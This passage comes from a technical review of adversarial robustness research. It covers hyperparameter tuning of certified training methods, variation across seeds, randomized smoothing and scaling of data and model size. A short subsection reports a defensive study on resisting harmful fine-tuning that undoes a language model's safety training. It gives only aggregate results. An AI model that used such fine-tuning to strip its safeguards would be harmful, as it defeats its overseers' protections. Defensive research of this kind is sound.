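The search measures improvement by the area under the front. Suppose a front has two networks, one with 70% clean and 60% certified accuracy and the other with 80% and 50%. The area under this front is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.47. A new network with 76% and 57% would add a rectangle of 0.06 × 0.07, or 0.0042. A network with 69% and 59% would add nothing, because the first network is better on both accuracies.

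Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, all with the same network design, but the searches differed in compute and completeness. At 2/255, the search took 96 hours for IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. Over the last 25 trials of each search, the area under CROWN-IBP's front grew by 2.9% while MTL-IBP's did not grow, so more trials might have improved CROWN-IBP's results further.

The search may also have discarded some of the best MTL-IBP configurations because it scored them with fast bounds instead of the full verifier. At radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network had 64.41% certified accuracy with the full verifier but only 23.31% with the faster CROWN-IBP bounds. Among the ten MTL-IBP configurations that Kaulen and colleagues certified at this radius, the rank correlation between the fast and full scores was only 0.33, compared with 0.74 for IBP.

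### Results at small and large radii

The table compares Mao and colleagues' networks with one network from each of Kaulen and colleagues' fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Grid search (Mao and colleagues) | Front search (Kaulen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
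| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
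| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

The code doesn't seem to explain these gains. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their own library, the results were mostly close to the published ones.

CROWN-IBP improved most at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues describe the gain as nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier result. One network on their front beats the original CROWN-IBP result by 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 5.9 points of certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 9.3 points in the original papers, 7.3 points after the grid search and 3.6 points for the networks in the last column.

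Tuning may not account for all of this. Mao and colleagues used a version of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding the true class's margin over each other class. Kaulen and colleagues turned loss fusion off for CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. The original CROWN-IBP didn't use loss fusion either, but it also had a different architecture and no batch normalization.

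At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the front that combines all four methods. SABR reaches the highest clean accuracy. MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, at 64.61%, but SABR's best is 64.49%, and a change of seed could easily reverse that small difference.

On TinyImageNet, SABR again leads where clean accuracy is high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. MTL-IBP improved by 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points of certified accuracy over the best earlier figure for each. SABR improved more, by 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy over its results after the grid search. The size of its box probably explains this, since Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4, while the best configurations in the new search had τ at 0.001 or 0.002.

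MTL-IBP's large advantage over SABR on TinyImageNet therefore came mostly from SABR's settings. This supports the view of De Palma and colleagues that the exact form of an expressive loss matters little. But equal tuning increased MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP at this radius, from 8.2 points of certified accuracy in the original papers to 9.1 points after the front search.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP leading where clean accuracy is high and SABR and MTL-IBP leading where certified accuracy is high. IBP's front runs from 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy to 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified. MTL-IBP's runs from 58.82% clean and 32.55% certified to 51.87% clean and 35.74% certified. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Their results were similar on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where tuned IBP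 reached 94.00% certified accuracy and the newer methods did no better.

The search by Kaulen and colleagues may have underrated SABR at 8/255 because it limited τ to 0.5. One of their best SABR configurations was at that limit, and Mao and colleagues had used 0.7. The best TinyImageNet configurations were at the lower limits for τ and α. Kaulen and colleagues also trained on batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128, although they had seen larger batches reduce performance.

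The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues checked which of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images each of their six methods could certify at 8/255. All six failed on 5,206 images, while about 766 would be expected if the failures were independent. All six certified 2,268 images, compared with an expected 18. Some images are evidently much harder than others for all these losses. The six networks had the same architecture and training images, so these counts can't show whether a different network or more data would help.

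### Which settings mattered

Kaulen and colleagues used functional analysis of variance (fANOVA) to find out which settings had the most influence. This method fits a model that predicts a score from the settings, then measures how much of the variation in the predictions comes from each setting. For each value of a setting, it averages the predicted score over all the values of the other settings. A setting is important if this average varies a lot from one value to another.

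A small made-up example shows the calculation. Suppose the model predicts these certified accuracies for two settings.

| | Short warm-up | Long warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight on clean loss | 50% | 52% |
| High weight on clean loss | 58% | 64% |

The overall average is 56%, and the variance of the four numbers is 30. Averaged over warm-up length, a low weight on the clean loss gives 51% and a high weight gives 61%. The variance of these two averages is 25, so the weight explains 25/30, or 83%, of the total variance. The averages for short and long warm-up are 54% and 58%, with a variance of 4, so warm-up length explains 13%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between the two settings, because a long warm-up helps more when the weight is high.

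Kaulen and colleagues' main findings were as follows.

- **κ**, which shifts the weight from clean to certified loss during the ramp-up, was highly important for IBP and CROWN-IBP on every benchmark. At 2/255, the IBP network with the highest clean accuracy began the ramp-up with 98% of the weight on the clean loss, while the one with the highest certified accuracy began with 26%. Many later papers had followed Shi and colleagues in dropping this transition.
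- **τ and α** were among the most important settings for SABR and MTL-IBP respectively. The best values of α on CIFAR-10 were about 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255, but between about 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255.
- **The training radius** was influential for SABR on every benchmark and for MTL-IBP on many. For IBP, a larger training radius gave higher certified accuracy at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet.
- **Warm-up length**, the number of epochs on clean loss before the ramp-up, helped explain MTL-IBP's improvement at 2/255. Its best configurations used four or five warm-up epochs, while earlier work had used at most one.

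These importance scores depend on the ranges searched. A setting looks less important if the researcher allows only a few similar values, so τ would probably have looked less important within the narrow range that Mao and colleagues tried. The scores also rank settings within one method, so they can't show how much of the difference between two methods is due to tuning.

One test by Kaulen and colleagues suggests that tuning a single setting can come close to a full search, although they say that the best trade-offs depend on complex interactions between settings. They took De Palma and colleagues' published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and varied only α, training 20 networks at each radius. On bounds that are quick to compute, the full search did better in places at 2/255 and otherwise about the same. Someone who already has good settings may therefore not need 300 trials, although finding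 those settings also takes work.

### Tuning on the test set

Both teams chose their settings using the same images they reported scores on, as is common in this field. This can inflate a score, because some settings happen to suit those images. Even a tutorial for CTRAIN, the library that Kaulen and colleagues used, tunes and evaluates an MNIST network on the same test set.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches, choosing configurations on a validation set (a random 20% of the training images) and then evaluating them on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set always dominated those tuned on the validation set at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

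But holding out a validation set also reduced the training data in this experiment, apparently from 50,000 images to 40,000. Kaulen and colleagues do not describe retraining the chosen configurations on the full set. The documented workflow of RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* does not include retraining either, and instead loads the network saved during the search and tests it directly.

The missing images could account for a noticeable part of the gap. Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz networks gained about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. Going from 40,000 to 50,000 images is about a third of a doubling, so at that rate it would add about 1.6 points. The figure for IBP-based training may be quite different, but 1.6 points is more than many of the gains papers report. Retraining the chosen configurations on all 50,000 images would show how much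 of the gap comes from tuning on the test set.

Lucky runs also inflate the results. The search trained each configuration only once, so whether a configuration reached the front could depend on its seed. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected CIFAR-10 configurations at 2/255 with three seeds each. In the averaged results, some configurations dominated others, so they no longer formed a front.

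*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* counts a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation it observed across seeds. This is a lenient threshold for comparing single runs. The large improvements for SABR on TinyImageNet and CROWN-IBP at 2/255 hold up despite this, but the exact order of methods along much of the CIFAR-10 front is uncertain. Kaulen released 145 networks from the final fronts in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*. Other researchers can use them to check the reported scores, but would have to train new networks to measure the effect of the seed.

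### Newer methods against retuned ones

Neither comparison included the two distillation methods from 2026, AD-CERT and CC-DIST. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy on all five of their benchmarks, but on TinyImageNet, older methods have higher certified accuracy when tuned as thoroughly as Kaulen and colleagues tuned them. One retuned SABR network beats AD-CERT by more than half a percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy. Retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and only slightly lower clean accuracy.

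On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still performs slightly better than retuned MTL-IBP. At 2/255, its clean accuracy is 0.1 points higher and its certified accuracy 0.5 points higher than those of the retuned MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher and its certified accuracy 0.1 points higher than those of the best MTL-IBP network.

CC-DIST is more likely to be a real improvement on TinyImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares it with CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that uses no teacher. CC-DIST had higher clean accuracy (43.86% against 41.31%) and higher certified accuracy (27.61% against 26.45%), with standard deviations of 0.4 points or less. It also did slightly better on both measures than the retuned SABR network, which reached 42.10% and 27.42%.

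Tuning could still account for part of CC-DIST's advantage over CC-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues searched for better CC-IBP settings only on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, their search improved MTL-IBP by 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points of certified accuracy over the grid search. These gains are larger than those the teacher added to CC-IBP. A similar search might also improve CC-DIST and AD-CERT, so distillation may be able to achieve better results than their current scores.

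## How much seeds matter once networks are trained for robustness

Networks trained for robustness vary far less from seed to seed than the ordinary MNIST networks that Le and Cao certified, whose scores had a standard deviation of almost 29 points at one radius. In nearly all reported repeated runs of robust training, the standard deviation is below 1 point. Seed variation of that size is too small to explain gains of several points, but it could reverse many leads of a few tenths of a point.

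### Reported spreads

The table below lists standard deviations across seeds for several kinds of robust training. The TRADES figure comes from Pang and colleagues. The next two come from *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), which proposes ADR, a method that trains a network partly on its own predictions. Mao and colleagues trained six IBP-based methods with three seeds each, and the table gives the lowest and highest standard deviations among the six.

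The two Lipschitz rows are only rough substitutes for repeated runs. Altstidl and colleagues trained each of these networks three times, with 1, 5 and 10 million generated images. The number of images made no consistent difference, so the three results stand in for runs that differ only in their seed.

| Training | Dataset and radius | Measure | Runs | Seed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
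| TRADES | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy | 5 | 0.10 |
| Plain adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | 5 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training with ADR | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | 5 | 0.13 |
| Six IBP-based methods | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Certified accuracy | 3 each | 0.03–0.10 |
| Six IBP-based methods | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Certified accuracy | 3 each | 0.05–0.21 |
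| Six IBP-based methods | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified accuracy | 3 each | 0.09–0.68 |
| Six IBP-based methods | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified accuracy | 3 each | 0.18–0.62 |
| Six IBP-based methods | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Certified accuracy | 3 each | 0.19–0.42 |
| LOT (Lipschitz) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Certified accuracy | 3 | about 0.06 |
| SortNet (Lipschitz) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified accuracy | 3 | about 0.54 |

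On CIFAR-10, scores typically varied less across seeds for adversarial training than for IBP-based training. ADR raised average accuracy under PGD from 52.6% to 54.91%, a gain more than ten times either method's standard deviation across seeds, so differences between seeds can't explain it. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that five seeds gave similar results on CIFAR-10, including under AutoAttack. In the other adversarial training studies described earlier, scores varied by about 0.1 to 0.4 points across repeated runs.

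In Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, certified accuracy varied about 500 times as much across seeds as clean accuracy. The gap was much smaller in Mao and colleagues' results for certified training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the typical standard deviation across their six methods (the root mean square) was 0.42 percentage points for certified accuracy and 0.36 for clean accuracy. At 8/255, the figures were 0.35 and 0.31. In their results, certified accuracy was noticeably less stable than clean accuracy only on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where it varied about 3.5 times as much.

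The tests themselves add little noise. AutoAttack uses random starting points, but *RobustBench* (2020) reports nearly identical scores for each of four networks across four attack seeds. Verifiers also tend to give the same results. When Mao and colleagues ran two verifiers on the same networks, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. Software can matter about as much as the seed. *RobustBench* reports that changing the version of a standard code library shifted one network's clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points.

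### What three seeds can show

Melis and colleagues compared their method, AD-CERT, with two earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They used three seeds for each method, and the table gives the averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.76% ± 0.09 | 36.75% ± 0.07 | 35.78% ± 0.15 |
| CC-DIST | 53.73% ± 0.54 | 35.67% ± 0.28 | 34.68% ± 0.32 |
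| MTL-IBP | 53.54% ± 0.68 | 35.42% ± 0.30 | 35.05% ± 0.90 |

They conclude that AD-CERT is more accurate and more stable. The evidence for stability is weak, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Even if scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For AD-CERT's certified accuracy, that interval is 0.08 to 0.94 points. The estimates for MTL-IBP do differ widely, with 0.90 points here and 0.18 in Mao and colleagues' tests of the same method, network design and radius.

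This uncertainty affects how reliably a single run of each method shows which is better. One run of MTL-IBP would beat one run of AD-CERT about 21% of the time given the averages and spreads in the table, but only about 1% of the time using Mao and colleagues' figures for MTL-IBP (an average of 35.23% and a standard deviation of 0.18).

The evidence that AD-CERT is more accurate is stronger but still mixed. AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by 0.73 points in the table, but that is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance. It leads Mao and colleagues' runs of MTL-IBP by only 0.55 points, but that is about four times the standard error. It leads CC-DIST by 1.10 points, more than five times the standard error. But CC-DIST's published score of 35.52% is well above its average here, so most of that lead probably comes from the settings or the teacher.

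At least AD-CERT's own headline score doesn't seem to depend on a lucky seed. It was 35.84%, almost the same as the three-seed average.

### Why robust training narrows the spread

Robust training could reduce the effect of the seed in two ways. A robust loss favors stable predictions, so it should place the decision boundaries at similar distances from the images whatever the seed. It might also leave fewer images whose distance to a boundary is close to the tested radius, so that a small shift in the boundaries changes fewer results.

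In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) give figures that help separate these effects. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that would fool each network, then used the results to estimate accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
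| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.33% |

If a new seed moved every boundary 10% further from the images, the ordinary network's score would rise by about 3 or 4 points at a radius of 0.1, and the adversarially trained network's by about 3 points at a radius of 0.5. The adversarially trained network's curve is much flatter, but 10% of a larger radius is a larger shift, so the two effects nearly cancel.

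With adversarial training, however, the standard deviation across seeds is only 0.1 to 0.2 points. On a curve like this one, that means the boundaries shift by less than 1%. The spread therefore seems to be narrow mainly because different seeds end up with almost the same typical distance. This is a rough estimate, since the spreads come from other networks and mostly from ℓ∞ attacks. Le and Cao's experiment also used a different architecture and only 100 test images, so the training loss may not explain the whole contrast.

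### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Fast adversarial training can be extremely sensitive to the seed. To save time, it often replaces the many small steps of PGD with a single large one. The network sometimes learns to resist this single-step attack without becoming robust, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Let t be the fraction of the full step that the attacker takes, and suppose the correct class leads by

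1 − 6t + 6t²

At t = 0 the lead is 1 and falling steeply, so an attacker following the gradient moves in this direction. A single-step attack goes straight to t = 1, where the lead is 1 again and the network is still right. At t = 0.5, the lead is −0.5 and the network is wrong. The training attack never tests that point, so the loss stays low, but PGD finds it easily.

The collapse is usually abrupt. Within about an epoch, accuracy under PGD can fall almost to zero while accuracy against the single-step attack rises. Unlike in robust overfitting, accuracy under PGD also collapses on the training images.

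Single-step training is usually stable at small radii and usually collapses at large ones. Near the critical radius, the same configuration can work with one seed and collapse with another. If four runs reached 45% accuracy under PGD and a fifth collapsed to zero, the average would be 36% and the standard deviation 20 points. Neither number would describe any of the five networks, so reporting how many runs collapsed and the spread among the rest is more useful.

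Fast training can be more consistent than this. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. With up to 20 pixels changed, two fast methods with a smoothed loss averaged 63.0% and 62.1% robust accuracy over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6 points. Two slower methods had standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.7 points. A smoother loss makes a single step a better guide to the worst case, which should make this kind of collapse less likely.

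### Two sources of variation in randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, an image's certified radius depends on how much a network's output varies across noisy copies of the image, and on how much the output for the same copy varies between networks trained with different seeds. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reduced this variation by replacing the single network with an ensemble.

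A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the correct class's lead over its only rival follows a bell curve across noisy copies, with average m and standard deviation s. The share of votes for the correct class is then Φ(m/s), and the formula for the certified radius reduces to

σ · m / s

Halving the variation in the lead would therefore double the radius. If k networks have the same m and s, and the correlation between their leads on the same noisy copy is ρ, averaging their outputs changes the standard deviation to

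s · √( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k )

With m = 1, s = 1 and σ = 0.25, the correct class wins 84% of a single network's votes, and the certified radius is 0.25. An ensemble of five such networks with a correlation of 0.7 lowers the standard deviation to 0.87, which raises the correct class's share of the votes to about 87% and the radius to 0.29. The ensemble improves on a single network only because the different seeds make the networks respond differently to the noise.

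Horváth and colleagues found that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of the best single network in each ensemble, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Picking the best seed would therefore not have matched the ensembles. The improvement was largest for images near the decision boundary, where a slightly more consistent vote can determine whether an image gets a useful certificate.

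An ensemble should also make the final score depend less on any one seed, which is a separate benefit from a larger radius. But smoothing is already slow with one network, and an ensemble has to run every noisy copy of the input through all of its networks.

### Differences that come from the test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, test-set scores varied considerably between runs, but the networks would have had almost the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. A network with a lucky seed therefore scores higher mostly because it happens to suit the images in the test set. Le and Cao report that in one of Jordan's experiments, the correlation between the same networks' scores on two test sets was only 0.031.

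Jordan also found that errors on different images are approximately independent, so knowing that a run gets one image wrong is almost no help in predicting whether it will do unusually badly on the others. Suppose that each run has an independent 50% chance of classifying each of 1,000 images correctly, out of a test set of 10,000, and that every run gives the same result on the rest. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or about 16 images. That is 0.16 percentage points of accuracy, even though no run is better than another.

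Jordan traces this variance to a form of calibration across repeated runs. With two classes, say cats and dogs, take all the images that a share p of runs label as cats. Calibration means that a share p of those images really are cats. A run is then wrong on such an image with probability 2p(1 − p), while the image contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, exactly half as much. For n test images, the variance of accuracy is therefore

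error rate / (2n)

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. Changing the settings could not reduce it without also changing the error rate or the calibration.

The coin calculation gives a rough way to check whether the same is true of robustness. If failures are independent, the seed standard deviation on 10,000 images is at most 0.5 points, and only if every image is as likely to fail as not, like a fair coin. The 0.18 points for plain adversarial training would require about 1,300 such images, which is plausible. This spread could therefore come entirely from the test set, in which case a lucky seed would do no better on new images.

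Certified training probably does produce lasting differences between seeds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the typical standard deviation between seeds is 0.42 points. If each image's result varied independently from seed to seed, that would require about 7,100 images with a 50% chance of being certified. But Mao and colleagues' six methods all certified the same 4,311 images and all failed on another 2,350. Runs that differ only in their seed should agree at least as often as different methods do, so at most about 3,300 images should have results that vary between seeds. Independent variation in those images could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.29 points. With three runs for each of six methods, a measured value as high as 0.42 would then occur only about 1% of the time. The results at 8/255 support the same conclusion, with a measured standard deviation of 0.35 points and an expected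 value of at most 0.25.

Some seeds apparently lead to networks that are easier to certify, though the differences are only a few tenths of a point. Training several certified networks and keeping the best could bring a small but real benefit. Doing the same with adversarial training might bring almost none.

### Similar scores, different failures

Two networks with the same robust accuracy don't necessarily resist attacks on the same images. If a network has an independent 50% chance of resisting attack on each of 1,300 test images, any two seeds will disagree on about 650 of them, even though their total scores will typically differ by only about 20 images. The standard deviation of robust accuracy therefore understates how much the seed affects results on particular images.

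Networks trained for robustness still share most of their failures. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train a seven-layer and a five-layer network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The larger network had no certificate for 620 of the 10,000 test digits, and the smaller one had none for 771. Both lacked a certificate for 526 of the same digits, while only about 48 would be expected if the failures were independent. Two networks of the same design trained from different seeds would presumably overlap at least as much.

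Paiton and colleagues' results also suggest that some images are harder to protect than others. They trained MNIST networks with and without adversarial training, using five seeds for each, and measured how large a change was needed to fool them on one image. This distance varied less across the five seeds than across images for a single seed, so they used only one seed for each of their CIFAR-10 networks. The evidence is limited because it covers only one image in detail, and because even a small variation in distance can change the result for an image near the tested radius.

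The seed may affect the direction of the most damaging change to an image more than the size of that change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, found that networks with the same architecture but different initial weights each had its own vulnerable spots. This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' result, since an image can be equally close to the decision boundary in two networks but in different directions. A change that fools one network may then fail against the other.

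The 2019 paper defends a network by splitting it into blocks, training several versions of each block from different initial weights, and picking one version of each block at random whenever the network runs. With two blocks and ten versions of each, the share of PGD attacks that failed rose from 29% to 61%, averaged over several attack strengths. This probably overstates the gain in robustness, because the random switching changes the gradients that plain PGD follows at every step.

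### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Seeds also complicate comparisons of robustness to attackers who change a model's weights rather than its input. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop further training on harmful examples from undoing a language model's safety training. They measured the share of answers to malicious requests that a moderation model flagged as harmful, averaged over three seeds.

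BECON had the lowest harmful share in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, an earlier method called Booster had a share of 2.19%, compared with 2.48% for BECON. The comparison includes no standard deviations, and a lead that small could easily reverse with different seeds. In another combination, BECON's share was 4.24% and Booster's was 19.22%, a gap much harder to attribute to chance.

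## Whether data, model size or compute explains robustness at scale

The most robust networks are usually large, trained on many images and trained with a lot of compute, so it is hard to tell which of the three explains their robustness. In the CIFAR-10 results from Huang, Chen and Lin, for example, images, training time and architecture all changed together. Compute is also hard to separate from the other two because it is roughly the size of the network multiplied by the number of images it trains on, so increasing either one increases compute.

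### Varying size, data and image quality separately

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10. They used eight sizes of one convolutional design, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images had seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. They lowered the quality mostly by running the same diffusion model for fewer steps.

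The loss, the training attack and the optimizer stayed the same. A separate search determined the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data.

They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and E is a floor that more parameters or images cannot lower. Making a network larger while keeping the same images helps less and less because the second term does not shrink. The formula accounts for image quality by multiplying both B and E by a power of (1 + FID), so worse images raise the floor.

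Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to results from four of the seven quality levels, and it accurately predicted the loss for two held-out levels. It fitted poorly when they included the lowest-quality images, which needed a more complicated formula.

The fit also predicts the best use of ten times the compute. With good images, it is to train a network about 3 times as large on about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, the network should be 5.4 times as large, with only 1.9 times as many images. So neither network size nor data dominates when the images are good, but extra images help much less when they are bad.

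Wang and colleagues set the previous record of 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy with a network of 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The gain of 0.9 points is several times the usual spread between seeds in adversarial training. A larger network can therefore be a worse choice if it leaves too little compute for data.

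Their best network, with 94 layers, reached 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 300 million different generated images, or 500 million counting repeats.

Progress since then has been modest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench at this radius was 75.28% in July 2026. That network has the same 94-layer design but adds MeanSparse, a post-training modification that suppresses small variations in its internal features, so scale probably contributed little to the extra 1.57 points. However, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may have missed later progress.

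### The predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their 94-layer network used. They estimate that this would take 25,000 high-end processors about 3,000 years.

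The compute estimate is a strong argument against relying on scale alone, but the height of the plateau is much less certain. The researchers built a floor into their formula, following earlier work on language models. They also fitted a simple power law without a floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, below the floor of 0.55 or 0.56 that their other two formulas give for the same images. Experiments at around 10^21 operations can't show which formula is right.

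To find out why a limit might exist, three of the researchers also classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a different animal.

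The close match could be a coincidence. The study had only three human participants, all researchers on the project, and the attack targeted only one network. Attacking a different network would produce different images and perhaps a different human score. Still, the invalid images are good evidence that a radius of 8/255 sometimes lets an attacker change what a small photograph shows. Excluding them would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

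### What 36 public models can show

Training hundreds of networks is expensive, so another approach is to compare networks that already exist. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 public image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change:

- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness;
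- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks;
- objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds;
- ordinary damage such as blur and noise;
- artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and sketches.

These changes have no norm bound and are not computed to fool a particular network, so they test a broader kind of robustness than AutoAttack does. A model that classifies the changed images correctly may still fail under PGD. The score is the attack success rate, the share of images originally classified correctly that the model gets wrong after the change.

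The table shows how the average attack success rate changes, in percentage points, according to two ways of fitting the same results.

| Fit | Ten times more training images | Ten times more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor alone | −3.16 | −13.39 |
| Both factors together | −0.46 | −12.53 |

The apparent benefit of data almost disappears in the joint fit because large models tend to have large training sets. Zimmerli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the two. Among their models, a network trained on ten times more data tends to be about 1.6 times as large. In the joint fit, that difference in size accounts for 2.7 of the 3.16 points and the data for the other 0.46.

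To get the joint fit, they used principal component analysis to convert the logarithms of the two sizes into uncorrelated components, fitted a linear function to these, and converted the result back. Because they kept both components, this gives the same answer as an ordinary regression on the two logarithms. The fit adjusts for model size but not for architecture, training method or data quality.

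Data quality matters. Zimmerli and colleagues found that, at the same dataset size, models trained on web-crawled images had an attack success rate about 6.6 points higher than other models. Web-crawled datasets are usually larger, so fitting all models together hides some of the benefit of more data. Ten times more data was associated with a 3.16-point drop in attack success rate across all models, but with a drop of about 4.4 points in each group when the two were fitted separately. Ignoring model size, by contrast, exaggerates the benefit of data.

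Comparisons within one architecture also suggest that the joint fit underestimates the effect of data. For one design of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. For BEiTv2, another image model, an increase from 1.2 million to 14 million images lowered it from 25.4% to 20.1%. These drops equal about 3.5 and 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in data. The BEiTv2 comparison also added a stage of training, so the extra images may not explain the whole drop.

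DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, about half the 20% that the joint fit predicts for a model of its size and data. It was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity.

That is plausible, but DINOv2 also has its own training method. Swinv2-L, trained on only 14 million images, departs from the trend even more. Its attack success rate was 16.8%, while the joint fit predicts about 30%. Data selection, architecture and training recipe could each explain such departures, and comparing 36 models that differ in all three can't show which one does.

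### What happens when architectures match

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel measured this drop for 186 robust networks by comparing them with ordinary ones, and the results show how much such a comparison can change when the networks are more alike. The table shows the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Best ordinary network | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
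|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
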